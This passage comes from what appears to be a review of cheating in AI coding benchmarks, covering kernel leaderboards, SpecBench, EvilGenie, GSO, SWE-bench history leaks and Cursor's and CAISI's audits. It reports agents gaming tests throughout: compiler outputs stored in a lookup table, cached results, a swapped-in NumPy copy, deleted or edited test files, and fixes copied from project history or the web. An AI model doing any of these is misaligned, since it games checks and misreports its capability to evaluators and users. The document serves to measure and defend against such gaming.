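The official site marked Amazon's kernels for all 235 problems as correct. On the 209 problems of these three boards, their average speedup over the baseline was 4.40. Excluding one kernel with a speedup of 1,062 lowers the average only to about 4.3. In April, Lin, Modi and colleagues had reported an average speedup of 1.38 on the same 235 problems after three weeks, in *Speeding up GPU kernels by 38% with a multi-agent system*, but their baselines may have been different.

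Agents can therefore reach the top of a leaderboard without seeing their scores on it. Amazon did not run the same search with official scores, so it is unknown whether hiding them helped.

### What people passed on

The separation was incomplete because people could see both the leaderboard and the search. They chose which kernels to submit and when. From 25 October they also used the standings to decide how many child agents worked on each problem, moving slots from problems where they were safely in first place to those where they were close behind it.

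This is optimisation-loop leakage, since official results influenced the search while it was still running, but it carried little information. A slot count sets how many children the controller can start, but contains nothing about what is wrong with a kernel or how the official evaluation differs from the local one. The board shows scores to six decimal places, far more precision than the Ladder would allow, but the agents did not receive them.

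The standings probably affected Amazon's ranks more than its speedups. On each board, 73 to 85% of the total gain in local score came in the first 15% of the run. The later gains were small, but Qu and colleagues found that they determined many of the ranks on individual problems. Amazon ranked first on 89 of the 209 problems.

People also decided when to publish results. Rivals overtook Amazon on L2 on 7 November and on Quantization on 8 November. Late on 10 November, just before the date of the reported standings, Amazon regained both places by publishing more of its results. The 4.40 speedup does not depend on rivals' results.

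Qu and colleagues write that no agent saw an official score, rank or submission result. This is easier to believe of the child and controller agents than of the lead agents, which packaged and submitted the kernels and fixed faults in the harness. The paper does not explain how the team kept submission results from the lead agents.

At least one kind of official result led Amazon to change its checks. The site rejected three submissions for one problem because they took more than 300 seconds to compile, although Amazon's machines had built two of them in under three minutes. The team then added a build-time check for every later submission. Learning about a compile limit does not inflate a score, but testing earlier under the site's conditions could have prevented the failures.

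A person can also pick up design ideas from a leaderboard. *The 1.2 ms Eigensolver That Never Ran* is a programmer's account of competing on another leaderboard, where rivals' code was hidden but their file names were visible. One name suggested a family of algorithms, which the programmer then tried. Amazon's staff added design directions to some agents' prompts. None of these directions contained a score or a rank, but Qu and colleagues do not say whether the standings had inspired any of them.

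The agents had internet access, so they could have found official information themselves. The leaderboard is public, and the team behind the April result has published its solutions. Amazon audited the agents' shell commands every day, but the paper doesn't mention blocking access to the leaderboard or the published solutions.

### Known sizes and faster clocks

Withholding official scores cannot stop agents from tuning kernels to the official input sizes if the agents already know those sizes. Several of Amazon's kernels use different code for different sizes. On one L1 problem, a child combined a kernel that was good at small inputs (1.93 speedup) with one that was good at large inputs (1.40), and the combination reached 2.10. The official evaluation does not test whether such combinations work well at other sizes.

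Amazon's local scores were higher than its official ones on all three boards. Different clock speeds explain this more simply than overfitting does. The official machine fixes its processor clock at 1,500 MHz, while Amazon's GPUs ran at up to 1,965 MHz, 1.31 times as fast. NVIDIA measured the baseline times at the slower speed, so Amazon's local speedups compared a baseline on a slow clock with a kernel on a fast one.

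Suppose that only arithmetic limits the kernel in the earlier example, which takes 4 ms on the official machine. At 1,965 MHz, the same code takes about 3.05 ms, which raises its speedup from 2.5 to 3.3 and its score from 0.80 to 0.88. A kernel that mostly waits for data from memory gains less, because the memory has its own clock.

Two of the submitted kernels can be compared directly. One had a speedup of 13.69 on Amazon's machines and 11.03 on the official one, and the other had 25.42 and 20.67. The speedups on Amazon's machines are 1.24 and 1.23 times the official ones, within the factor of 1.31 that the clock could explain. The input sizes were the same on both machines, so the drop cannot come from a failure on new sizes, but the comparison also doesn't show whether the kernels would fail on them.

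The averages in the table are harder to interpret, because the best local kernel for a problem was not always the one on the public board. Amazon could remove the effect of clock speed by using an option in NVIDIA's harness to lock its GPUs at 1,500 MHz, then timing the submitted kernels again. Any remaining gap would point to lucky timings or other differences between the machines.

People chose which kernels to submit using an estimate of each kernel's official score, corrected for the clock. They wrote down each correction rule before looking at the official results used to test it, and adopted the rule only if it passed. The right correction varied between kernels, so the estimate could be wrong for a new design.

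The agents never saw the corrected estimates, which may have hurt their search. A faster processor clock helps arithmetic-heavy kernels more than memory-bound ones, so the local timings could rank two designs in the wrong order. Giving the agents a machine with the official clock speed would have solved this without revealing any official score.

### Tests on unpublished sizes and extreme inputs

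Amazon's own checks went beyond the official ones. A robustness check tested kernels with extreme input values and on new combinations of the published sizes, sizes missing from the benchmark, and sizes above its range. When every child ran this check itself, it took up an estimated quarter of the time that agents held the GPUs. The team therefore limited the automatic check to each problem's new best kernel and repeated it with many random seeds before each submission.

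The stricter standard sometimes meant using a slower kernel. On one L2 problem, the fastest kernel gave correct results at every size but overflowed on extreme inputs, because its 16-bit format cannot hold numbers above 65,504. The team dropped the kernel, and the problem's speedup fell from 1.62 to about 0.48, less than half the baseline's speed. By 11 November, this problem was no longer slower than the baseline, and only two others were.

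On another L2 problem, the fastest early kernel had a speedup of 5.73 and passed the benchmark's own tests, but its rounding errors grew too large on some of the extra sizes. Fixing this lowered the speedup to 4.17. The search continued from the corrected kernel and eventually found a design with a speedup of 15.20.

Of the new best kernels that Amazon checked, 95.9% passed. The system reported failures to the controller and the agents could respond, so this pass rate is not an independent measure of how well the kernels generalise. The extra tests were therefore visible tests. They could still find bugs, but they checked only correctness, so they would have missed slow, neglected code like that in Gallego's kernels.

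Some faults were found only by inspecting the code or the scorer. One kernel passed every automatic check but was rejected in code review because it fell back on an existing library, and that benchmark problem ended at 0.30 times the baseline's speed. For a time, Amazon's scorer also accepted kernels that had run on only some of the configurations, and the team demoted them after finding the error. Reading all the code was not feasible because half of the final kernels had more than about 7,000 lines.

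### Rules in the prompt

Amazon told its agents the rules against reward hacking and also enforced them in code. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), at the Chinese company Intellifusion, relied more on instructions. In their paper *Agentic Kernel Optimization*, agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 sped up three kernels from FlashInfer-Bench. In early runs on one kernel, the reported speedup sometimes exceeded 1,000×. The harness reused memory locations for its inputs, so the agent's code could return stored outputs, as Qwen3.8-27B's code did in HPCAgent-Bench.

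Luo and colleagues responded by adding a rule to every agent's first prompt that banned storing results by the identity of the input, reusing results between runs, and other shortcuts that depended on particular test cases. If a kernel had a cache that would also be useful in practice, the agent had to report the kernel's speed with and without the stored data.

They do not report how often agents cheated before and after the rule. The agents also had instructions for a contest harness that copies the inputs between runs, and this copying makes the trick harder regardless of the prompt. No one reviewed the kernels' code. The best evidence that the gains were real is the contest's official evaluation, in which the kernel that had once shown false speedups ran 1.71 times as fast as the FlashInfer library's version.

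A speedup above 1,000 can be real. Another of the three kernels was 1,101 times faster than PyTorch. Its task is to select the 2,048 highest-scoring positions in a text. If the text has no more than 2,048 positions, all of them qualify, and the kernel can skip the scoring. The text was this short in 69 of the 128 test cases. Unlike a stored output, the shortcut gives the right answer for any text this short.

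The wording of a rule can greatly affect how often a model cheats. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* describes a small test of o3, an older OpenAI model, on a task from an AI research benchmark. The model cheated in all ten runs, and clearer instructions did not help. An instruction that referred more directly to the model's situation reduced cheating to three runs in ten. That rate would still be far too high for a leaderboard that keeps each team's fastest result, because one undetected cheat among many honest attempts could take first place.

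## Hidden tests and code review in SpecBench, EvilGenie and GSO

Researchers disagree about which checks best catch benchmark cheating on ordinary software. SpecBench (May 2026) relies on hidden tests. EvilGenie (November 2025) found that hidden tests added little to what a language model noticed by reading the code. GSO, a benchmark of speed improvements, added a language-model judge because agents kept passing its tests with patches that gamed them.

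### Single features and combinations in SpecBench

In each of SpecBench's 30 tasks, the agent writes a whole system from a specification. The reference solutions range from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. Zhao and colleagues give the agent visible tests that check one feature at a time, then score its program on hidden tests that combine those features. In the SQL database task, for example, separate visible tests cover joining two tables, grouping rows and filtering the groups, and a hidden test combines all three in one query. The average task has 59 visible tests and 93 hidden ones.

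The visible-hidden gap is

Δ = s_visible − s_hidden

where each s is the share of tests that the program passes. The web-server task has 31 visible tests and 144 hidden ones. A server that passed all 31 but only 36 of the 144 would score 100% and 25%, a gap of 75 points.

Zhao and colleagues made about 2,000 runs with three coding agents: Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, and the open-source agent OpenCode with several other models. Most visible scores were close to 100%, but hidden scores varied widely. Claude Code's average gap between visible and hidden scores was 43 to 48 points across three search methods. The worst gaps grew with task size, with the 90th percentile rising by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution, although the fit was loose (R² = 0.21).

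Smaller models had larger gaps. Zhao and colleagues ranked the models by their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and concluded that less capable models hack more. But when every model scores almost 100% on the visible tests, the gap is about 100% minus the hidden score. Weaker models would then have larger gaps even if no model gamed the tests, because their software passes fewer hidden tests.

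### Poor integration or gaming

A program that meets the specification would pass both sets of tests, so Zhao and colleagues count any positive gap as reward hacking. But a gap can also come from an honest failure to meet the specification, such as when a programmer gets every feature working on its own but fails to make them work together.

Many of the gaps resemble those on the SQL task, where agents often wrote a separate routine for each feature, with no shared record of which columns the joined table contained. One such database passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues do not consider this deliberate, and they found that deliberate exploits were rare among the programs they classified.

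The most blatant exploit occurred in the C compiler task. Codex ran the visible test programs through GCC, an existing compiler, and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its compiler only looked up answers in this table, so it scored 97% on the visible tests and 0% on the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler that scored 53% on the visible tests and 43% on the hidden ones, but the search selected the table because its visible score was higher.

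The hidden scores rank these two programs correctly. The gap is less reliable on its own, because a compiler that fails every test has a gap of zero.

If agents neglected combinations only because the visible tests did not reward them, adding combined tests to the visible set should close the gap. On the SQL task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, but that task has only 11 hidden tests, so the improvement amounts to about three tests. The gap grew by 25 points on the C compiler task and hardly changed on several others. Zhao and colleagues infer that some combinations are hard to implement, which supports the explanation of poor integration.

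Zhao and colleagues also tested a compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision in a separate project. Its developers had checked it against more than 900 C programs from GCC's test suite. It scored 97.8% on SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% on the hidden ones. Most of the failures were on 61 hidden tests that check whether the compiler reports an error for an invalid program, such as one that calls a function with too many arguments. Zhao and colleagues see this as reward hacking against GCC's suite, which contains only valid programs. But the developers had not used SpecBench, so the 14.5-point gap cannot come from tuning the compiler to its visible tests.

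A control group of agents given only the specification could separate the two explanations. Any gap between that group's scores on the visible and hidden tests would have to come from the difficulty of the hidden tests. Only the additional gap among agents that were given the visible tests would be evidence of overfitting.

### Three detectors in EvilGenie

*EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared hidden tests with other ways of finding reward hacking. The researchers took 154 hard programming-contest problems from the benchmark LiveCodeBench and gave each agent a folder containing the problem, the testing script and most of the tests with their answers. The agent could solve the problem, copy the answers into its program or edit the script. The researchers held back 30% of the tests for each problem, up to a maximum of ten, without the agent's knowledge.

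In the main comparison, they ran Codex with GPT-5, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and used three detectors:

- The hidden tests flagged any program that passed every visible test and failed at least one hidden test.
- A script flagged any change to the test files, including deletion.
- A language-model judge read the problem and the final program, but not the tests, and classified the program.

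A person then reviewed the 27 suspicious cases.

The hidden tests flagged 14 programs.

| What the reviewer found | Programs |
|---|---|
| Reward hacking, such as hard-coded answers | 7 |
| A rule of thumb that does not solve the general problem | 3 |
| A correct method that was too slow | 3 |
| An honest solution that missed a special case | 1 |

Four of the 14 flags were therefore false alarms. Each of these four programs failed just one hidden test.

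The hidden tests also missed some bad programs. Three of Claude Code's solutions used a rule of thumb that passed every visible and hidden test, because the hidden tests were a random sample of the original tests, which did not cover enough different cases. Other programs contained hard-coded answers but failed even the visible tests, so the hidden tests did not flag them.

The script that monitored the test files flagged only Gemini CLI. In one case the agent removed the time limit from the testing script, and in five it deleted the test files after passing. Its solution was correct in all six cases.

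The judge did better. On the problems with a clear correct answer, GPT-5 raised one false alarm when reviewing the Codex and Claude Code programs and missed no known hack. GPT-4.1 made no errors. Gabor and colleagues concluded that a judge is highly effective in clear cases and that hidden tests add very little.

Nine of the 154 problems were ambiguous, usually because the harness accepted only one of several correct answers. One problem asks for a pair of numbers. For one input, any pair of the form (A, 1) is correct, but the harness accepts only (20250126, 1), so an agent can hardly pass without hard-coding that answer. On these nine problems, the GPT-5 judge raised two false alarms and missed two hacks. In both misses, the agent had matched an incorrect test, which the judge could not know without seeing the tests.

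The evidence for the judge is limited, since only four of the hacks by Codex and Claude Code were on unambiguous problems. A judge that catches half of all hacks would catch all four about 6% of the time. The researchers also checked only a sample of the programs that no detector had flagged, so they would probably have counted a hack that escaped every detector as honest.

The comparison also depends on what the detector is for. EvilGenie aims to count attempts at cheating, including failed ones. A benchmark that only needs a valid score can ignore a program that hard-codes a few answers and fails anyway. The hidden tests did fairly well for that purpose, since no program with hard-coded answers passed all of them on the unambiguous problems.

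### Harder cases for model judges

Later studies found that judges have more trouble outside contest problems. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tested judges on 517 records of coding sessions, 249 of them honest. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the records, with instructions to make the hacks subtle, and software engineers checked them. GPT-5.2 scored 45% when it read one session at a time and 63% when it could compare several.

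These scores average two F1 scores, one for hacked sessions and one for honest ones, so they are not the share of hacks found. F1 combines the share of flags that are right with the share of cases found. Random guessing would score about 50% on a balanced sample, so the judge was no better than chance on single sessions. The models were particularly poor at detecting hacks that can only be recognised by understanding what the code is supposed to do. Because the sessions were invented and deliberately subtle, the scores do not measure how judges perform on typical agent code, but they show that EvilGenie's result does not hold everywhere.

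Agreement between model judges doesn't prove that their verdict is correct either. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), a study of machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 gave the same verdict on 93.6% of runs. A human reviewer also judged some cases, mostly difficult ones, and agreed with the models on 18 of the 23 where the models agreed with each other.

A judge can still find errors that hidden tests miss, such as the four hacks that two model judges found among the KernelBench-Verified kernels. In one, Gemini 3 Flash had replaced the calculation of a vector's length with the constant √32. The vector has 32 parts, each normally of length 1, so the constant is correct unless a part is empty. The benchmark's random inputs never produced an empty part, but the judges identified the assumption in the code.

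Both judges were wrong to flag the other two kernels, and their instructions caused the error. Zhang and colleagues had asked them whether each kernel was correct for arbitrary inputs, including other shapes, although their own rules allow tuning to a fixed shape. Judges therefore need to be told exactly what the benchmark permits.

### Majority votes on GSO patches

*GSO* (Shetty, Jain and colleagues, 2025) has 102 tasks from ten software projects, including NumPy. Each task comes from a real code change in which a developer made the project faster. The agent gets the code from before the change and one performance test. The prompt, which appears on Epoch AI's *GSO* page, includes an instruction not to over-optimise for that test's inputs. The final grade uses all the task's performance tests. To succeed, the agent's patch must give correct results and reach at least 95% of the speed of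 the developer's version.

The benchmark combines speedups with the harmonic mean, which is n divided by the sum of 1/s over the n speedups s, so an agent cannot use one enormous speedup to hide a serious slowdown. If a patch makes one test 1,000 times faster and another ten times slower, the geometric mean is 10, but the harmonic mean is only 0.2.

Some patches still gamed the tests. *Hungry, hungry reward hackers, and how we catch them* (Shetty and Jain, November 2025) introduced HackDetector, which gives GPT-5 the tests, the expert's patch, the agent's patch and written criteria for what counts as a hack. GPT-5 judges each agent patch several times independently. HackDetector takes the majority verdict and uses its share of the votes as a measure of confidence.

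| Hacks counted | Share of all attempts |
|---|---|
| All | 30% on average |
| Those that passed the correctness tests | 18% on average |
| Those that also met the 95% speed requirement | 1–5% |

For the worst models, such as o3, as many as 30% of attempts were hacks that passed the correctness tests. On average, those tests stopped about 40% of the hacks. The speed requirement removed most of the rest, so hacks that affected the leaderboard made up far less than 30% of attempts.

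A rate of 1 to 5% on 102 tasks still means one to five false successes per model, which matters when scores are low. In the original experiments, every model solved fewer than 5% of the tasks, and Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest score in the winter update from GSO (2025), at 25%. When Shetty and Jain removed the suspected hacks, o3 fell from second place to sixth and Kimi K2 from fifth to tenth.

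Better tests would have caught some of the hacks. In one task, a library needs to check whether the row numbers in a list are consecutive, because it can fetch consecutive rows faster. Claude Sonnet 4.5's patch checked only the first, middle and last numbers. The list 0, 1, 2, 7, 4 passes this check, so the program returns row 3 instead of row 7. A Gemini model made another library faster by deleting code that the library needs to save certain objects. Both patches passed because no test covered the broken behaviour.

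In its most elaborate hack, o3 wrote a patch that made Python load a different copy of NumPy from the one o3 was supposed to improve, then added fast functions to that copy. No choice of test inputs would reliably have exposed this, because the results could be correct even though the harness was timing the wrong software.

### Disputed hacks and false alarms

It is not always clear whether a patch is a hack. In another NumPy task, GPT-5 had to speed up the exponential function for 16-bit numbers. There are only 65,536 such numbers, so its patch calculated every answer once and then looked them up. This table covers every possible 16-bit input, unlike SpecBench's table of compiler outputs, which worked only for the visible tests. Shetty and Jain call the patch a hack because it replaces a built-in NumPy function with a wrapper that speeds up only one case and loses some of the function's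 other features. A reviewer could also call it a reasonable idea that was badly implemented. Shetty and Jain acknowledge that the definition of reward hacking can be "surprisingly ambiguous".

They tuned HackDetector by manually checking hundreds of the hacks it had found. This helps reduce false alarms but cannot show how many hacks the detector missed. They report neither a false-alarm rate nor a miss rate.

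Repeated votes only help with random errors. If GPT-5 misjudged a patch in 20% of votes, independently each time, a majority of five votes would be wrong about 6% of the time. But if it makes the same error on every vote, the majority will be wrong too.

The expert's patch shows the judge what a real improvement looks like, but it could also bias the judge against a different approach. Chen and colleagues examined ten public submissions on the 450 GSO and SWE-fficiency tasks whose reference patches met their benchmark's rule in every replay. On 384 of these tasks, at least one submission matched or beat the reference patch. Unless many of those submissions were hacks, a good patch may often look quite different from the expert's.

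False alarms can outnumber real finds when cheating is rare, as with Bertran and colleagues' reproduction test. Gabor and colleagues cite a false-alarm rate of 4.6% and a miss rate of 16.7% from the evaluation organisation METR, on tasks more complex than their own. At those rates, a detector reviewing 97 honest patches and 3 hacks would flag about 4.5 honest patches and 2.5 hacks. Removing every flagged patch from a leaderboard would remove more honest patches than hacks, so a person should check the flags first.

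### Weak tests in SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a widely used set of 500 real bugs in Python projects, each with tests that decide whether a fix is correct. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) measured how often these tests accept a wrong fix. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote deliberately incorrect patches for 49 of the tasks in three rounds, and in the second and third it could learn from the failures of the first. At least one incorrect patch passed on 14 tasks (28.5%).

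A more persistent attacker might have succeeded on more tasks. The sample is small (the 95% confidence interval is roughly 18 to 42%) and covers only 2 of the benchmark's 12 projects. Rajan found a similar rate, 4 out of 16, in a second collection of tasks called R2E-Gym, with only one attempt per task.

Rajan then compared the results of 134 public submissions on the same 49 tasks. Among tasks that human reviewers rated equally difficult, the pass rate was 14.14 percentage points higher where the tests were weak (95% interval 11.80 to 16.48). Rajan takes this as evidence that models more often produce wrong patches that pass when the tests are weak.

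The interval is probably far too narrow because it treats the submissions as the sample, although all 134 face the same 14 tasks with weak tests and 35 with stronger tests. If average pass rates vary between tasks with a standard deviation of 30 points, the difference between random groups of 14 and 35 tasks has a standard error of about 9.5 points. A gap of 14 points or more in either direction would then occur by chance about 14% of the time. The tasks with weak tests may also be easier in ways that the human ratings miss. Inspecting the patches that passed would give more direct evidence by showing how many are wrong.

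The audit also showed that a model judge can approve broken tests. To repair 11 of the tasks, Rajan had a language model write stricter tests and another model judge whether they would stop the incorrect patches. The judge approved the repairs for ten tasks, but 65 of the 105 new tests failed when Rajan ran them on the correct solutions. One test expected a function to decode HTML, but the function encodes it. The judge had considered what each test was meant to check and missed that the test was broken. Rajan repaired nine of the tasks by requiring every new test to pass on the correct solution first and allowing further attempts when one failed.

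### What each method catches

Hidden tests and judges therefore fail in different situations. The table uses cases from this section and from Gallego's Metal experiments.

| Failure | Example | Hidden tests | Model reading the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong behaviour on many inputs | Compiler that looks up stored outputs | Catch it | Would probably catch it |
| Wrong behaviour on rare inputs | Check of only three row numbers | Catch it only if they include such an input | Can catch it |
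| Lost speed on new inputs | Carry-less multiplication kernel | Catch it only if they measure speed | Can easily miss it |
| Illegitimate route to a correct result | Loading another copy of NumPy | Usually miss it | Can catch it if the code shows the trick |

A slowdown is the hardest failure to find by reading code, because it may depend on how the compiler uses the chip's memory and leave no visible sign.

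For a benchmark score, it makes sense to run the hidden tests first because they require few resources and their results do not depend on how convincing the code looks. A judge can then read the programs that pass, and a person can check any that the judge flags. Measuring how often agents try to cheat requires reviewing the failed programs too.

A reviewer needs a record of the agent's actions to tell whether it worked out a correct fix or copied it, because the final code can be identical in both cases. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team combined a filter for badly specified training tasks with a monitor that reviews the agent's actions as well as its final patch. Across three versions of SWE-bench, the share of tasks the agent solved by hacking fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, while the share it solved legitimately rose from 40.22% to 60.53%.

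## Past fixes and test files within reach in SWE-bench

SWE-bench consists of bugs that developers have since repaired. An agent may have access to the tests that grade its fix or to the developers' repair, which it can sometimes copy. A copied repair passes because it is correct, unlike Rajan's incorrect patches, which passed because the tests were weak.

### How a repaired bug becomes a task

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) started with about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. A pull request is a proposed code change that maintainers merge into the project if they accept it. The researchers kept merged requests that resolved a reported issue and also changed the project's tests. They then ran those tests before and after applying the rest of the change, and kept a task only if at least one test went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 tasks.

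The agent gets the issue text and the project's code from just before the fix, without the new tests. When the agent finishes, the harness applies its changes and runs the new tests. The harness also runs tests of features that already worked, typically about 51 per task.

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) is a harder version of SWE-bench, built at Scale AI. It has 1,865 tasks, of which 731 are public and the rest private. The average reference fix changes 107 lines in four files. To keep the tasks out of training data, the team chose public projects whose licences discourage commercial reuse, but a licence doesn't stop an agent from looking up a fix during a run. Another version, SWE-bench Multilingual, has 300 tasks in nine programming languages, according to *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026).

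### One lookup reveals everything

An agent needs many rounds to learn from scores what a hidden test checks, but a single lookup can reveal the whole answer. If each line of code has 30 characters and each character carries about one bit of information, a 107-line fix contains about 3,200 bits. A harness that returns only "better" or "not better" would need about 3,200 rounds to reveal as much.

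Limiting feedback therefore doesn't prevent this kind of leak. A second set of hidden tests wouldn't expose it either, because a correct fix passes new tests as well.

CAISI, the centre at NIST that evaluates AI models, calls the problem "solution contamination" to distinguish it from training-data contamination. Sealing the environment cannot remove a fix the model memorised in training. OpenAI cited training-data contamination as one of the reasons for its decision in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*.

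Solutions can leak from the project's version history, the internet or leftover files. The history supplied with a task may include changes made after the bug. In *GameLogicBench* (2026), agents had internet access while working on tasks based on existing games, and four of the five configurations tested retrieved the original source code. CAISI found a solution accidentally left in a configuration file in Cybench, a set of hacking challenges.

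An agent can also learn from a leftover program that a solution exists. In one SWE-bench Multilingual task, an agent tried to reproduce a 2019 bug, but the machine had a newer version of the program where the bug no longer occurred. The agent concluded that someone had fixed the bug and went looking for the fix.

### Cursor's stricter harness

That case comes from Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool and its own model, Composer 2.5. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain compared scores from Cursor's standard harness with those from a stricter one. The stricter harness replaced the project's entire history, past and future, with a single snapshot of the current code, and restored the original history only for grading. It also blocked network access except to an approved list of sites for installing software packages.

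| Model | Fall on SWE-bench Pro | Fall on SWE-bench Multilingual |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Under 1 point | Under 1 point |
| Claude Opus 4.8 Max | 14.1 points | 9.1 points |
| Composer 2.5 | 20.7 points | 7.5 points |

On SWE-bench Pro, Opus 4.8 Max fell from 87.1% to 73.0% and Composer from 74.7% to 54.0%. The restrictions also made the progress between model versions look smaller. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting led Opus 4.6 by 14.8 points in the standard harness but by 6.0 in the stricter one. Composer dropped from ninth to last among the 18 combinations of model and effort setting. Cursor had little to gain from publishing this result about its own model, although it promotes a rival benchmark built from private code.

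Cursor also had a language model review 731 runs of Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro. In 57% of them, the agent found the published fix online and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9%, it took the fix from the project's history. The agent retrieved the fix in 63% of successful runs.

These percentages overstate how much retrieval raised the score. Runs with a retrieved fix contributed about 55 of the 87.1 points, but the score fell by only 14.1 points in the stricter harness. If the review was accurate, the model could solve about three-quarters of those tasks without the fix.

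Part of the fall may also come from faulty tests. OpenAI audited 27.6% of SWE-bench Verified, choosing tasks that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of these had tests that reject correct solutions. The developers' own fix passes such tests, so an agent that copies it succeeds where an agent with a different correct solution fails. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro tasks are also faulty.

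### Removing only the later history

Cursor's comparison changed the history and the network access together. Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues at Amazon's cloud division (2026) tested the effect of the history alone in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*. They ran models on the 731 public SWE-bench Pro tasks with the internet switched off, first in the official environment and then in a copy that kept the code and earlier history but removed all history from after the bug.

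| Model | Official environment | Later history removed | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder Next | 57.75% | 43.39% | 14.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.45% | 50.58% | 6.87 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.67% | 50.01% | 3.66 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.90% | 56.58% | 3.32 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 58.57% | 57.45% | 1.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.00% | 54.50% | −0.50 |

Of the 13 proprietary models tested, only Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had scores that changed by more than 1.12 points. With five runs per task, each score has a 95% margin of error of about 1.6 points. The margin for a difference between two scores is about 2.3 points, so the smaller changes could be chance. But a leak that only some models use can distort a ranking. Opus 4.6 fell from third to eighth among the 13, below the older Opus 4.5.

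Gupta and colleagues also counted the tasks that an agent solved after displaying the reference fix. For GPT-5.4, these were 5.33% of all tasks, more than the 3.32-point fall, so the model could probably have solved some of them unaided. For Opus 4.6, they were 4.67%, less than that model's fall. The count leaves out tasks where the agent learned the answer from a related change or a description of the fix.

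Opus 4.6 lost almost 7 points in this experiment but less than 1 in Cursor's, although Cursor removed more. Similarly, removing the later history from SWE-bench Multilingual lowered Opus 4.7's score by 8.0 points in *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026), compared with 1.6 to 5.1 points in Cursor's stricter harness. None of the eight models compared in *Claw-SWE-Bench* scored higher after the removal.

Different instructions and tools could explain these discrepancies. When Gupta and colleagues told Qwen3.6 27B to consult the project's history before editing, its score in the official environment rose from 51.40% to 66.81%. Jain also found that agents tried to cheat more often when told to work without stopping. Jain concludes that newer models cheat far more than older ones, but Amazon's result for Opus 4.6 suggests the harness can matter as much as the model's age.

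### Legitimate help lost with the leaks

The earlier history of a project can show why a line of code exists or which change introduced a bug. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes an agent that, before editing anything, searched the supplied history for an earlier repair of the same fault and found the answer. A developer might well have done the same. The researchers blame the benchmark for supplying the project's full history along with the bug, and note that if only the history or only the web is blocked, an agent can still look for the fix in the other.

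Blocking the network can also remove part of the task description, because some issues link to web pages or images. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) acknowledges this but blocks web access anyway. Jimenez and colleagues found embedded images in 2% of SWE-bench tasks, but in 32% of those from the plotting library Matplotlib.

We cannot tell from Cursor's figures how much of the fall came from losing such help. Opus 4.6 lost almost nothing, so the tasks seem solvable without the web or earlier history, but a model that relies on them more could lose more. Cursor could measure this by adding a third harness that, like *BeyondSWE* (2026), keeps the earlier history and removes only the later changes. It could also allow access to general documentation online while blocking sites that host the project.

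CAISI found that its agents used the internet mostly to install software packages, and now runs its coding evaluations entirely offline. For cybersecurity tasks, it allows package installation and selected sites. It also warns that overly strict rules can make a model look less capable than it would be in real use.

Another option is to use private code, whose fixes are not on the web. Deng and colleagues use 276 tasks from companies' own projects. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 9.1% of these, compared with 42.7% of the public tasks. Leaked history probably explains little of this gap, because removing it lowered the same model's public score by only 0.16 points in Amazon's experiment. The private tasks may be harder.

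### Reviewing the agent's actions

CAISI used several language models to search its records of past evaluations for cheating. Each model received the full record of a run, the score, the intended solution, and a list of known ways to cheat, with examples of what did and did not count. Each model rated its confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI reported cases with an average rating of at least 5. People then checked every reported case of successful cheating.

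Across 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks, the reviewers found that only o3 had successfully used a newer version of the code, which it did on two tasks. Claude Opus 4 sometimes viewed later changes but never the reference fix. Cursor's much higher rates came from a newer model on a different benchmark, so the comparison doesn't show how quickly the behaviour has spread.

CAISI recommends starting with reviewers that flag too much, then correcting their instructions as people check the flags. Telling the reviewers the intended solution made them more reliable. But a fix that matches the developer's is weak evidence of copying, because many bugs have an obvious fix. In Amazon's experiments, 22 of about 30 successful runs on one SWE-bench Verified task made the same changes as the developer.

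Reviewers also have to distinguish reading past changes from reading the future fix. The review instructions in *FrogNano* (2026) treat the first as normal debugging and the second as a leak, and say that confusing the two is the most common source of false alarms. *Yet Even Less* instead counts a successful run as a failure if the agent used either of two common commands for viewing history, even if it read only old changes.

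Evaluators can also publish their records and settings for others to check. When SWE-bench users discovered the history leak, they could use the public records of leaderboard submissions to assess which results it had affected. CAISI learned that other evaluators had been running SWE-bench Verified without internet access by reading their records, while its own agents were online.

### Isolating the tests and the grader

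An agent that can't access the fix could still read the tests or change the software that grades it. In *Zero2Repo* (2026), where agents build whole projects from a specification, the agent's environment contains no hidden tests. After the agent submits its work, the harness copies the project into a fresh environment without network access, adds the tests and runs them. It discards anything the agent installed or changed outside the project folder.

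*BeyondSWE* also grades in a fresh environment and restores the original test files first. SWE-bench Verified restores its tests too. CAISI found that several models had tried to edit those tests, and that every attempt failed because the tests were restored. The model o3 also tried and failed to make the tests run a newer copy of the software it was supposed to repair.

| Defence | What it prevents | What can still leak or go wrong |
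|---|---|---|
| Removing later history | Copying the fix from the project's files | The fix may be online |
| Restricting the network | Finding the fix or tests online | An approved site may host a newer version |
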